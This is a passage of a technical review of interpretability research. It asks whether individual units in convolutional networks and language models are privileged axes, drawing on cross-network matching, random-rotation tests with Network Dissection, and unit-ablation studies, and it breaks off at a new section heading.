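The AlexNet results don't support this for object classes. No unit at conv5 was local in this strict sense, and Agrawal and colleagues found that class selectivity rises from conv1 to fc7. The results from the small networks also complicate the idea that dropout spreads features over many neurons. Their average number of local units rose from 18.4 without dropout to 20.7 at AlexNet's dropout rate of 50%, and to 73.8 at 90%.

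### The missing comparison with random directions

Agrawal, Fong and Gale give good evidence that no single conv5 filter suffices for most objects. None of these studies compared filters with random directions, so their results don't show that the filters are arbitrary axes. The baseline in Agrawal's plots is a random filter, not a random mixture of filters. Fong and Vedaldi compared filters with directions trained to fit each concept, which should beat the best filter even if the filters are far better than random directions.

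To test whether the filters are privileged, one could repeat Agrawal's count after applying the same random rotation to every list of 256 pooled values. The same linear classifiers, trained on the rotated values, would perform as well as before with all 256 axes. One would then sort the new axes by weight and count how many it takes to reach 90%. If the filters are privileged, this count should be higher than the count for the original filters.

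A count of 40 out of 256 is hard to interpret without this control, because sorting makes the weight look concentrated in a few filters even when the axes are arbitrary. If a class's weight vector pointed in a random direction relative to the axes, its 16 largest weights would hold about a third of its squared length, the largest 40 about 57%, and the largest 100 about 86%. The 15 filters for people and the 16 for Broden's objects may hint at some alignment with the axes. But squared length doesn't convert directly into average precision or overlap with an outline, so one would have to run the count on rotated axes to find out.

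## Whether separately trained networks learn the same units

Another way to test whether units are arbitrary axes is to check whether networks trained from different random starting weights learn the same units.

### What arbitrary axes would predict

Suppose two networks have learned the same information at conv5, and x and y are the vectors of their 256 unit values for the same image. If the units are privileged, then y ≈ Px, up to a positive scale factor for each unit, where P is a permutation matrix that only reorders the units. If the units are arbitrary, then y ≈ Qx, where Q is a dense rotation that mixes all 256 units.

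These two cases give very different correlations between units. For simplicity, suppose the first network's units are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Under a permutation, every unit has a partner in the other network with a correlation of 1. Under a random rotation, the correlation between two units is an entry of Q, typically about 1/16 in size, and a unit's best match among 256 candidates has a correlation of only about 0.18.

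There could also be an intermediate case, in which each unit in one network mixes three or four units from the other. So it makes sense to look for one-to-one matches first, then count how many units from the other network it takes to predict each unmatched unit.

### Matching the units of four AlexNets

Li and colleagues trained four networks with nearly the same architecture as AlexNet. The networks differed only in their random starting weights. In AlexNet, the channels of some layers received input from only half of the previous layer, because Krizhevsky and colleagues had split the network across two graphics cards. Li and colleagues removed this split so that any grouping of units would come from training. The four networks' accuracy on the ImageNet validation set ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%.

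They then ran the validation images through the networks and correlated every unit in a layer with every unit in the same layer of another network:

cᵢⱼ = E[(xᵢ − μᵢ)(yⱼ − νⱼ)] / (σᵢτⱼ).

Here μᵢ and νⱼ are the means of the two units, σᵢ and τⱼ are their standard deviations, and E is the average over images and, in convolutional layers, over grid positions. Correlation does not depend on the scale of each unit, which is useful because ReLU leaves the scale arbitrary.

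They paired the units in two ways. In "semi-matching", each unit of the first network takes its best partner, even if another unit has taken it already. In "matching", every unit gets a partner of its own, and an algorithm picks the assignment with the highest total correlation. The table shows how many units in the first network had no partner in the second with a correlation above 0.5:

| Layer | Units | Share without a partner | Approximate number |
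|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 17% | 16 |
| conv2 | 256 | 37% | 95 |
| conv3 | 384 | 63% | 242 |
| conv4 | 384 | 92% | 353 |
| conv5 | 256 | 75% | 192 |

Match quality varied widely within a layer. At conv1, the best pairs had correlations close to 1 and the worst about 0.3. The image patches that most activated the two units in each of the best pairs looked nearly the same, while some units seemed to exist in only one of the networks. The results didn't depend much on using correlation. When Li and colleagues matched units by mutual information, which also picks up non-linear relationships, seven of the eight best pairs at conv1 stayed the same.

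A threshold of 0.5 is lenient, since at that correlation one unit accounts for only a quarter of the other's variance. But one-to-one matching can make two networks look more different than they are. Li and colleagues give the example of one network that represents faces with six filters and another that uses five. Five of the six filters may match well, but the sixth has to be paired with an almost unrelated filter, even though both networks represent the same faces.

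### Predicting one unit from a few others

To allow for such cases, they trained a linear map W to predict the units of one network from those of the other. It minimised

Σ (y − Wx)² + λ Σ |Wᵢⱼ|,

where the first sum is the squared prediction error and the second is an L1 penalty, which pushes weights to exactly zero. A larger λ leaves fewer units to predict from. If the networks differed by a dense rotation, the error should rise quickly as the penalty removes weights. If they differed by a permutation or a sparse mixture, a strong penalty should do little harm.

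The table gives the average prediction error for four of the six penalties they tried:

| Layer | λ = 0 | λ = 10⁻⁴ | λ = 10⁻³ | λ = 10⁻¹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 0.170 | 0.162 | 0.172 | 0.517 |
| conv2 | 0.372 | 0.337 | 0.392 | 0.514 |
| conv3 | 0.434 | 0.383 | 0.462 | 0.496 |
| conv4 | 0.478 | 0.423 | 0.477 | 0.488 |
| conv5 | 0.484 | 0.439 | 0.436 | 0.477 |

At conv1 and conv2, the error hardly rose as the penalty increased to 10⁻³. With that penalty, the map for conv2 used an average of 2.5 of the 256 available units to predict each unit. For conv1, Li and colleagues chose a slightly stronger penalty, which raised the error to 0.235, and the map used an average of 4.7 of the 96 available units. A dense rotation could not produce such small numbers.

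In layers conv3 through conv5, the maps predicted poorly even without a penalty, and Li and colleagues say they don't fully understand why. The largest penalty presumably sets nearly all the weights to zero, so a map that predicts nothing would have an error of roughly 0.5. The unpenalised map for conv5 did no better than that.

By the same measure, the conv2 result is weaker than it first appears. Two or three units predict a conv2 unit almost as well as the whole layer does, but even the best map removed only about a third of the error.

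Poor fitting may explain part of this. An unpenalised map can use any weights, including those of the penalised map, so with ideal fitting it should have the lowest error. In all five layers it did worse than the map with a penalty of 10⁻⁴, which suggests that 4,500 training steps were too few. *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, 2025) compared pairs of newer convolutional networks and found that linear maps still reached correlations above 0.5 in the deeper layers. So the later layers of Li's networks may have had more in common than these maps showed.

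Li and colleagues concluded that the networks use a mix of local and slightly distributed codes, though their evidence supports this only for conv1 and conv2. They also concluded that networks share small subspaces but not the axes within them. At conv1, for instance, they found groups of four units in one network that spanned about the same space as four units in the other. The axes may be arbitrary within such a group, but this is a much weaker claim than saying they are arbitrary across all 96 units.

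### Rotating one network before matching

Li and colleagues did not compare their matches with matches between random directions. The figure of 0.18 above can't serve as the baseline because it applies only to uncorrelated units. In a real layer, many units rise and fall together, so even random directions in two networks can correlate strongly. The right baseline requires rotating one network's activations at random and repeating the matching.

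Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, did this with a score that also works for layers of different sizes. With semi-matching, a wide layer can look similar to smaller layers that are unrelated to each other. Suppose networks X and Y have three units each, with no correlation between any unit of X and any unit of Y, and a larger network Z contains copies of all six. Semi-matching either X or Y to Z gives a perfect score, although X and Y have nothing in common.

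Soft matching prevents this by giving every unit a limited amount of weight. With the values of each unit centred and scaled to unit length, the score is

s(X, Y) = max Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ ⟨xᵢ, yⱼ⟩,

where ⟨xᵢ, yⱼ⟩ is the correlation between two units and the maximum is over all tables P of non-negative weights. Each unit of X has 1/Nₓ to distribute, and each unit of Y receives 1/Nᵧ in total, where Nₓ and Nᵧ are the sizes of the two layers. In the example, X and Z now score 0.5, because half of Z's units have no counterpart in X. When the layers are the same size, the score is just the average correlation under the best one-to-one matching.

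Khosla and Williams compared the "convergent basis hypothesis", that training leads different networks to similar units, with the "arbitrary basis hypothesis", that networks converge on similar spaces but with arbitrarily rotated axes. They drew a random rotation Q and applied it gradually, as Qᵅ, with α running from 0 (the original units) to 1 (the full rotation). If the axes are arbitrary, the score should stay the same as α increases.

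The score fell steadily in both early and late convolutional layers. The first comparison used two copies of ResNet20, a 20-layer image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. The score also fell in comparisons between ResNet20 and VGG16, which has a different architecture, and between networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Shared starting weights or a shared numbering of the units can't explain these drops.

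They also illustrated the effect at the first layer of AlexNet, where one can look at the weights directly. Many of the filters detect edges at particular angles, but after a random rotation of the filters, hardly any sign of edge detectors remained.

Kapoor and colleagues repeated the test across all the convolutional layers of four larger classifiers, using two ImageNet-trained copies of each. They took one value per channel, from the centre of the grid, and computed the correlation under the best one-to-one matching, before and after a random rotation of one copy. For each network, the table shows the lowest and highest results across layers:

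| Network | Original units | Rotated axes | Advantage of the original units |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.202 to 0.721 | 0.154 to 0.581 | 10% to 202% |
| ResNet50 | 0.225 to 0.791 | 0.143 to 0.739 | 3% to 181% |
| VGG16 | 0.288 to 0.746 | 0.181 to 0.599 | 22% to 81% |
| VGG19 | 0.292 to 0.799 | 0.171 to 0.562 | 42% to 90% |

Kapoor and colleagues describe the percentages as drops, but a positive score can't drop by more than 100%. The percentages must therefore be relative to the rotated score. At 202%, the original units score about three times as high as the rotated axes, so rotation lowers the score by about 67%.

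The rotated scores show why Li's threshold of 0.5 is hard to interpret. In at least one layer of ResNet50, randomly rotated axes matched the other network's units with an average correlation of 0.739. A correlation of 0.6 in that layer would not be evidence for privileged units, but it could be strong evidence in another layer of the same network. We can't tell from Li's figures how much less privileged conv4 is than conv1, because the baseline may differ between the two layers.

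The original units matched better than the rotated ones in nearly every layer, though in some layers the advantage was small, and one layer of ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-100 matched slightly better after the rotation. The average match also fell by about 15% after rotation in ResNet50 trained without labels, so the shared axes don't depend on training with class labels.

The match between original units was best in the early layers and weakened with depth. Rotation-invariant scores weakened too, which means that deeper layers of separately trained networks have less in common overall, so the weaker match doesn't imply that their units are less privileged. Testing that would require comparing, layer by layer, how much better the original units match than rotated axes do. The table doesn't allow this comparison because its ranges don't identify the layers.

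Kapoor and colleagues also computed the best match when one network could be rotated freely instead of only having its units reordered. Rotation consistently matched the networks better than reordering did, and allowing any linear map improved the match only slightly more. Convolutional networks therefore share more than their individual units, including some structure that appears only after a rotation.

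### Whether the penultimate layer is different

The original units apparently keep their advantage in the penultimate layer, although the 2013 finding might suggest otherwise. Kapoor and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Khosla, Williams, McDermott and Kanwisher as having found privileged axes in the penultimate layers of trained networks, but don't say how large the effect was.

*Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025), a later summary of that work, reports that the axes were consistent between convolutional networks with different architectures and learning objectives, between individual brains, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of input, such as images. This consistency would be hard to explain if each system's axes were arbitrary.

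These results can be consistent with the figures Szegedy and colleagues published. In the hypothetical digit layer described earlier, each digit had ten units of its own. A second network that learned the same kind of code would match the first unit by unit, and a random rotation would break that match. Random directions would still give coherent rows of images, though, because the images cluster by digit. So units in a penultimate layer can recur across networks even if their top images look no more coherent than those of random directions.

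The recurrence results count against the 2013 paper's broader conclusion that the natural basis is no better than a random one for studying the high layers, because the natural basis is better at least for comparing networks.

### Why the same axes might recur

Kapoor and colleagues attribute the shared axes partly to ReLU. Its outputs are never negative, and the only rotations that keep every list of non-negative values non-negative are permutations, which just reorder the values.

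This explains why a network can't use any arbitrary set of axes, but not why two networks would end up with the same ones. Brown, Vyas and Bansal treat these as separate questions in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*. They found that arbitrary rotations of a representation can't be inverted, unlike in a purely linear network, and then asked whether networks could perform equally well with different bases. One network might depend heavily on its own axes while an equally accurate network depends on different ones.

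One proposed reason for the convergence is that few solutions work well for a hard task, so networks that solve it should resemble each other. This idea is called the contravariance principle. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) extends it to single units, arguing that privileged axes emerge from the constraints of the task.

Kapoor and colleagues are sceptical of the principle because nearly all the alignment in their image classifiers appeared during the first pass through the training data, long before accuracy peaked. They think the statistics of the images and the architecture matter more than the final solution. But they tracked alignment over training with a score that allows free rotation, so their result shows when the networks come to share a space. The individual units could line up earlier or later.

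### A much weaker effect in transformers

When Kapoor and colleagues repeated the rotation test on a vision transformer, a transformer that classifies images, rotation made no detectable difference in any layer. They suggest this is because vision transformers use GELU instead of ReLU and often have no activation function at the penultimate layer. GELU alone is unlikely to explain the result, since it too allows only permutations and rescalings to pass through. A more likely reason is that they read each layer's "class token", a vector that collects information about the whole image. If they took it from the residual stream, no activation function acted on its coordinates.

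The residual streams of language models do show a small effect. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026), de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues compared 12 models from six families. They recorded how single coordinates responded to 627 sentences. They used some of the sentences to pair every coordinate in one model with its best-correlated partner in another, then measured each pair's correlation on the rest. They used Pythia-160M, a small open model, as the reference for all the others.

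The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference was small but appeared in all 12 pairs. A second copy of Pythia-160M, trained from different random starting weights, had the highest correlation with the reference, 0.30, but rotation lowered it by about the same amount. An effect this small would be easy to miss in a test on a few vision transformers.

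They also searched for the rotation that gave the best match on the training sentences, to see how far the original axes fell short. On held-out sentences, this rotation matched much better than the original axes. They therefore call the axes "partially canonical", and note that in vision networks the original axes come much closer to the best rotation.

In five sizes of Pythia, the advantage over random rotations was close to zero before training and averaged 0.014 at the end. Most of the increase came after step 30,000 of 143,000. In these models, at least, the shared axes come mainly from training and keep developing late into it.

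### Units that recur without being interpretable

Khosla and Williams say that most hidden units don't seem to be semantically meaningful but still matter for the network's performance. In their view, one advantage of soft matching is that it can compare such units without labels.

Some units are polysemantic, responding to both wheels and faces, for example. Li and colleagues suggest using their matching method to find out whether separately trained networks learn the same combinations. If a combination recurs, it is probably useful to the network in some way; if not, it may just be an accident of one training run. Recurrence would not make a polysemantic unit any easier to interpret, though.

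In Li's example of the face filters, the sixth filter might respond only to faces and still have no good partner in the other network. The 92% of conv4 units without a partner could include many meaningful units like this, so the figure doesn't estimate how many units are meaningless.

A layer in which a fifth of the units recur almost exactly could have the same average score as one in which every unit has a mediocre match. Only in the first case could a researcher pick out the recurring units and study them. Li's sorted correlations suggest that conv1 is closer to the first case, but the layer averages in the later rotation tests don't distinguish the two.

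Interpretability has to be tested separately from recurrence, by comparing the axes with something that already has a meaning. In the same language models, de Varda's group correlated single coordinates with linguistic properties, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant people find a word. For every set of properties, the original axes had higher correlations on average than randomly rotated ones, by 0.018 to 0.054. So the axes that recur in these models are also slightly more interpretable than random ones. For convolutional layers, Bau and colleagues tested interpretability by rotating conv5 and counting how many axes still matched a labelled concept.

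## Rotating a convolutional layer and counting its concept detectors

Bau and colleagues counted matches with Network Dissection, which scores each axis by how well it outlines things that people have already labelled in photographs. This rule doesn't depend on a viewer's impression, and it works for both single units and mixtures of units.

### From activations to a count of concepts

The photographs come from Broden, which merges five earlier datasets and covers 1,197 concepts. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels, and a pixel can have several. One in the leg of a black cat has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black". For each unit k, the procedure is:

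1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's value at each grid position.
2. Find the threshold Tₖ that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions.
3. Enlarge each grid to the size of its image by interpolation, and mark the area where the value is at least Tₖ.
4. For each concept c, compute the intersection over union of the marked area Mₖ and the labelled area L_c, which is Σ|Mₖ ∩ L_c| / Σ|Mₖ ∪ L_c|. The sums run over the images that have labels of the same category as c.
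5. Keep the concept with the highest score. If that score exceeds 0.04, the unit is a detector for the concept.

The score for the whole layer is the number of distinct concepts that have a detector, so ten dog detectors count once.

How strict the cut-off of 0.04 is depends on the size of the concept. If the marked area is 0.5% of the pixels, the formula implies the following:

| Share of all pixels the concept covers | Share of the marked area that must fall on it |
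|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8% |
| 1% | 12% |
| 5% | 42% |
| 12.5% | 100% |

A unit can therefore qualify as a detector for a small object even if more than 90% of its marked area lies outside that object, and no unit can qualify as a detector for a colour that covers more than an eighth of the pixels. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, the extended version of the paper, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) also varied how much of the image they marked. When they marked more, the labels shifted towards generic concepts such as colours.

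The method labels each unit with the best match among 1,197 concepts, so some units will qualify as detectors by chance, and the count means little without a baseline. Rotated axes provide a baseline because they are matched against the same concepts.

### An 80% drop at conv5

Bau and colleagues rotated the conv5 layer of an AlexNet trained on Places205, the set of scene photographs that Zhou and Khosla used in their count of object detectors. They filled a 256 × 256 matrix with normally distributed random numbers, then made its columns perpendicular and of unit length. This gives a random rotation Q, with every rotation in SO(256) equally likely. They then ran Network Dissection on the 256 rotated axes as if they were units.

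The rotated axes matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original units. If random mixtures of conv5 units were as meaningful as the units themselves, the rotation would have changed which concepts had detectors but not how many.

They also applied the rotation gradually, as Khosla and Williams later did in their matching test. A rotation of a 256-dimensional space turns 128 planes, each through its own angle, and Qᵅ turns each plane through a fraction α of that angle. A typical new axis gives its original unit a weight of about 0.90 at α = 0.25, 0.64 at α = 0.5 and 0.30 at α = 0.75. The number of concepts fell steadily as α increased and the axes moved away from the units.

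A single random rotation or a network trained on scenes might give an unusual result, so Zhou, Bau and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on an AlexNet trained on Places365, a related collection of scenes, and ten times on one trained on ImageNet. The number of concept detectors fell in both networks. It fell further in the Places365 network, which they attributed to its higher starting count.

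The ImageNet repeat is easier to compare with the 2013 figures, which also came from an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. But the two experiments still differ in layer and measure. The 2013 figures probably show fc7, which Network Dissection can't score because its units have no grid of values that could outline a region of the image. The drop in concept detectors at conv5 therefore contradicts the broad reading of the 2013 claim, that units are arbitrary in every layer, but doesn't test the claim about the last feature layer.

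The 80% drop is in the number of distinct concepts, not the number of axes that matched one. If every rotated axis responded to sky, the count would be one, although every axis would be interpretable. A cut-off can also exaggerate a decline, because a unit whose score falls from 0.045 to 0.035 is no longer counted. The average scores before and after rotation would show how much worse the matches became.

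### Retraining after the rotation

The rotation identity guarantees that some upper half of the network can use the rotated activations. Zhou, Bau and colleagues tested whether training would produce one. They froze the Places365 network up to the pooling step after conv5, gave fc6, fc7 and fc8 new random weights, and retrained them, once on the original activations and once on rotated ones. The original network's accuracy was 50.3%. After retraining, accuracy was 51.9% without the rotation and 51.7% with it.

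The mathematics predicts this near-tie. Replacing fc6's weight matrix W with WQᵀ undoes the rotation, and if the starting weights are independent draws from the same bell curve, WQᵀ is as likely a starting point as W. Each step of ordinary gradient descent on the rotated inputs then corresponds to a step on the original ones, so training does not favour either set of axes. The gap of 0.2 points is probably variation between training runs. The control would have given the same result even if the individual units had been meaningless.

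Brown and colleagues got a very different result by rotating at a different point. In a small convolutional network with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, they rotated a layer's weighted sums before the activation function. They then froze the network up to that layer and retrained everything after it. The network still lost accuracy after retraining, and the loss was larger for later layers. When they rotated and froze one layer after another, the error rose about as much as if they had left those layers untrained.

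The results differ because the Places365 rotation came after ReLU and Brown's came before it. The network therefore depends on its axes when it computes the features, but not when the next layer uses them. Neither experiment measures whether people can understand the units.

### Fewer detectors under batch normalisation

Batch normalisation is a training technique that shifts and rescales each channel so that its values have a standard mean and spread. Bau and colleagues added it to every convolutional layer of the Places205 AlexNet. Accuracy was 50.5%, compared with 50.0% for ordinary training runs, but the number of concept detectors at conv5 fell markedly.

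They suggested, as an intuition, that batch normalisation evens out the scale of the activations and so may let the network rotate its axes more easily during training, with an effect similar to that of their random rotation. Batch normalisation doesn't mix channels itself, and ReLU still acts on each channel separately, so the architecture privileges the same axes as before. Any rotation would have to be learned.

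Rotating conv5 of the batch-normalised network could test this. If its axes are already close to arbitrary, a random rotation should remove few detectors. One could also search for a rotation that restores the missing detectors. If none exists, batch normalisation has changed the features themselves, not just their orientation.

The later networks ResNet and DenseNet both use batch normalisation and had more distinct detectors than AlexNet. But their last convolutional layers are much wider, and Zhou, Bau and colleagues warn that the count may be biased towards large networks. VGG, which doesn't use batch normalisation, had the most distinct detectors as a share of the layer's units.

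Training without dropout also changed conv5, giving it more texture detectors but fewer object detectors, although AlexNet applies dropout only in fc6 and fc7. Bereska and Gavves suggest that dropout spreads features over many neurons in the layers where it acts. If so, this didn't stop object detectors from forming in the layer below.

### Layers that nobody rotated

All the rotation tests in both papers concern the output of conv5. The papers also report human ratings of all five convolutional layers, in which online workers saw 15 highlighted images for each unit of the Places205 network. A unit counted as interpretable if the workers agreed with a description that earlier raters had written for it. For these interpretable units, the workers then judged the earlier descriptions a second time, along with the labels from Network Dissection:

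| Layer | Interpretable units | Share of layer | Written descriptions accepted | Network Dissection labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 59% | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 49% | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 64% | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 67% | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 76% | 91% | 71% |

These ratings can't show whether units are privileged, because nobody rated rotated axes. Perhaps 59% of random directions at conv1 would also have seemed interpretable. Khosla and Williams found hardly any edge detectors after rotating AlexNet's first-layer filters, which makes this unlikely, but their check was informal and didn't include a count.

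The last column also shows why the automatic test would be hard to run on early layers. At conv1, workers accepted only 37% of the labels, because Broden has few labels for what those units respond to. Rotating that layer might barely change the count, because so few units had suitable labels before the rotation. A fair test would need either labels for edges, angles and frequencies or human ratings of both the original and rotated axes.

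### What the concept list leaves out

Zhou, Bau and colleagues list several ways a meaningful unit can fail the test at conv5 too. Broden has no label for the corner of a room, so a unit that responds to such corners would probably not count. A unit that responds to one kind of chair leg might fail because its overlap with all chairs is too small. The method also misses groups of units that represent a concept together, because it tests one axis at a time.

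The same gaps apply to the rotated axes, but may not affect them and the original units equally. The 80% drop is in matches to Broden's labelled concepts, which are mostly things with common English names. If units tend to respond to such things and random directions to patterns without a name, the limited vocabulary would make the difference look larger than it is.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability (2026)*, a later study of vision models, makes the related criticism that Network Dissection equates interpretability with alignment to concepts. It also objects that the method tests only the neuron basis, which is true of most of its uses but not of the rotation test.

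### Why a random direction is easy to beat

A random direction at conv5 gives each unit a weight of about 1/16. Even the largest positive weight is typically about 0.18, so the unit with that weight accounts for about 3% of the direction's squared length. A random direction is therefore a poor detector in any layer where single units respond selectively.

Suppose one unit responds to wheels with strength a, and 25 other units are equally active at the same position. The wheel unit contributes about a/16 to the value along the random direction. The other 25 contributions have random signs, so their sum is typically √25 × a/16, five times the wheel unit's contribution. Whether the position ranks in the top 0.5% therefore depends mostly on which other units are active, and the marked area will cover a mix of different things.

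The rotation test can show that conv5 has some selective axes near its units, but not that the units are the best axes. Suppose every feature were spread evenly over four units. The cosine of the angle between a feature and each of its four units would be 1/2, while with a random direction it would typically be about 1/16. The units would easily outperform random directions, even though no unit would point along a feature. Adding the right four units together would detect a feature better than any one of them.

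If a feature is spread evenly over m of the 256 units, its cosine with each of them is 1/√m. At m = 16 this is 1/4, still four times the typical value for a random direction. The units lose their advantage over random directions only when m approaches 256. Network Dissection therefore gives good evidence against a fully distributed code at conv5, but it can't distinguish a local code from a slightly distributed one. Fong and Vedaldi's learned combinations outlined most concepts better than the best single filter did, which suggests the code is slightly distributed.

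Bau and colleagues also tripled conv5 to 768 units and removed the fully connected layers, and the number of distinct concepts detected rose considerably. Going to 1,024 or 2,048 units added little. This is consistent with concepts having to share units in the narrower layer, but a wider layer also has more axes to test, and removing the fully connected layers may itself have affected the count.

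### Rotated axes with coherent top images

Both papers report fewer matches after rotation, but some remain. Zhou, Bau and colleagues compared the best unit for each of five concepts with the best rotated axis. For most concepts, the unit had both the higher score and the more coherent top images. The exceptions include heads, where a rotated axis had top images that looked highly consistent but still scored lower over the whole dataset.

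Someone using the 2013 procedure would have seen a coherent row of heads for this direction, but not the lower score. The 2013 paper and Network Dissection may therefore disagree partly because the first used a handful of top images and the second used thousands of images.

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) looked at many directions in GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier deeper than AlexNet. They started from an image of random noise and adjusted it step by step to increase the value of a unit or direction. In their experience, random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than units do. They give no figures for either rate. They chose the random directions in their illustration by hand because these were interpretable, so the illustration shows that such directions exist but not how common they are.

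They also show that a single unit can be harder to interpret than a combination of units. Unit 55 in one of GoogLeNet's middle layers responds to cats, foxes and cars, while adding a unit for black and white to a unit for mosaics gives a direction whose image is a black-and-white mosaic. That direction combines only two units, so it is far from random.

### Directions that score higher than units

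In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) looked for directions in an early layer that are easier to interpret than its units. They used a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10 and scored each direction by how similar the five images that activate it most are, according to a separate network trained to judge images. To check the score, they used the same similarity measure to predict people's answers in an earlier experiment, where participants saw the images that most activated a unit and guessed which of two new images would also activate it. The predictions were moderately good in early layers, with agreement of up to 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They were worse in later layers, so Klindt and colleagues worked mainly on the layer 1 module.

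They used K-means, a standard algorithm that groups nearby points, to sort the layer's activation vectors into 256 clusters, as many as the layer has units. They then used the centre of each cluster as a direction. These directions scored higher than both the units and directions from a sparse autoencoder. They still scored higher than the units when the researchers used images with more moderate activations, so the advantage doesn't depend only on extreme activations.

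Directions chosen from the data can thus score higher than single units, even in an early layer. But K-means picks out groups of images with similar activations, so the method itself partly accounts for the high similarity scores. Klindt and colleagues found the same advantage in an untrained network, which had learned no features that could lie along any axis. Training shifted what the directions had in common from low-level properties such as colour towards the labels of the images.

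They scored the sum of every pair of units but no random directions, which blend units much more heavily. Most sums scored lower than the better of their two units, though a good fraction scored higher. The more interpretable a unit was, the less adding another unit could raise its score. This agrees with the account of the rotation test above, in which mixing usually makes a selective unit less selective, but some combinations suit the data better than either unit alone.

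In Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues' *Local vs distributed representations* (2024), human observers also found features spread sparsely over several neurons easier to interpret than single neurons, especially in the deepest layers. Together with Network Dissection, these results suggest that single units are easier to interpret than random directions, and that well-chosen sparse combinations are easier still. None of these experiments measured all three on the same layer with the same score.

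That matters because scores can disagree. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) applied several common measures to sparse autoencoders trained on three vision models. The measures did not correlate with one another or with a new score based on how well a language model could predict a feature's activations from a description. So a direction that scores highest on the similarity of its top images won't necessarily score highest on intersection over union.

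### Moving the privileged axes

A rotation test shows that units differ from other directions, but not why. Klindt and colleagues suggest that ReLU contributes to this difference because it leaves some units active on their own, so each of them has to represent an image by itself. Consistent with this, units in their network tended to be less interpretable when their activity followed that of the rest of the layer. This correlation doesn't establish that being active alone makes a unit interpretable.

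*The Spotlight Resonance Method (2025)* tests the role of the activation function more directly by replacing the usual function with ones that privilege a different set of directions. After training, the activations clustered only around the new directions. The test didn't check whether these clusters correspond to concepts. If they do, Network Dissection should find more concept detectors along the new directions than along the units in such a network.

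For vision transformers, the argument for privileged units is still based largely on the architecture. *IRIS (2026)* examines how strongly the models' activations depend on a pattern's orientation. It compares three sets of axes: the raw coordinates of the residual stream, the neurons of the feed-forward layers, and the features of a sparse autoencoder. It treats the feed-forward neurons as privileged because GELU acts on each of them separately. None of the three sets is random, so the comparison can't show whether those neurons are tuned to orientation more sharply than arbitrary mixtures of them would be.

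## Removing single units and perturbing random directions

Network Dissection measures what a unit responds to, but not whether the later layers use it. To test that, researchers usually ablate the unit, which means setting it to zero and seeing how the output changes.

### Networks that memorise and networks that generalise

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, removed units from three kinds of ReLU network: a fully connected network with two hidden layers for MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet. In the convolutional networks, including the ResNet, they removed whole channels.

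They mainly wanted to know why some networks generalise to new images while others only memorise the training set. So they also trained networks on data with some or all of the labels shuffled. A network can learn shuffled labels only by memorising them. They then removed more and more units in random order and tracked accuracy on the training images. In the MNIST network they removed units from every layer, and in the other two only from the last three layers. The networks that had memorised shuffled labels were much more sensitive to the removals. Even with correct labels, networks that generalised better were less sensitive. Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks trained on unaltered data, the five that generalised best withstood removals better than the five that generalised worst.

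Removing units only tests directions along the axes. To test random directions, Morcos and colleagues added noise to all the units at once:

φ′ᵢ(x) = φᵢ(x) + s σᵢ εᵢ.

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of unit i over the training images, εᵢ is a random number from a standard normal distribution, and s sets the strength of the noise. Each draw of the noise pushes the activation vector in a random direction. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the memorising networks were again more sensitive.

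Both experiments compare memorising networks with generalising ones, not single units with random directions. Their results cannot be compared directly either, because the perturbations differ in size. In a layer of 512 units with equal variance, noise with s = 0.1 has an average squared length of about five times one unit's variance. Holding a single unit at its mean produces a change with an average squared length of one unit's variance.

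### The class selectivity index

Morcos and colleagues also asked whether the units that respond selectively to one class are the ones the network needs most. They measured selectivity with an index borrowed from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_−max) / (μ_max + μ_−max).

μ_max is the unit's average value for the class that activates it most, and μ_−max is its average over all the other classes. The index is 0 if the average is the same for every class and 1 if only one class activates the unit.

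A unit can have a high index and still respond to many classes. Suppose a unit has the value 1 for 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 0 for the rest. Then μ_−max is 99/999, or about 0.10, and the index is 0.82. On a dataset with ten classes, a unit that responds equally to five of them and not to the others has an index of 0.38, so values from different datasets are hard to compare.

Morcos and colleagues then removed each unit on its own and measured the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the effect of its removal on test loss. The correlation was 0.095 in the MNIST network, so selective units were barely more important than others. It was −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network, so removing selective channels did less damage. Most of this negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Selective channels were also no more important than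 the rest in the ImageNet network. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units, or the inputs that activate them most, may be misleading.

That conclusion goes too far for the early layers. A unit that detects vertical edges would have a low index because nearly every class contains vertical edges, yet the network may depend on it heavily. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they measured selectivity for classes, not features. Ukita (2018), discussed in Leavitt and Morcos's *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), found that removing units strongly tuned to edge angle hurt accuracy more than removing weakly tuned ones.

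### Damage to particular classes

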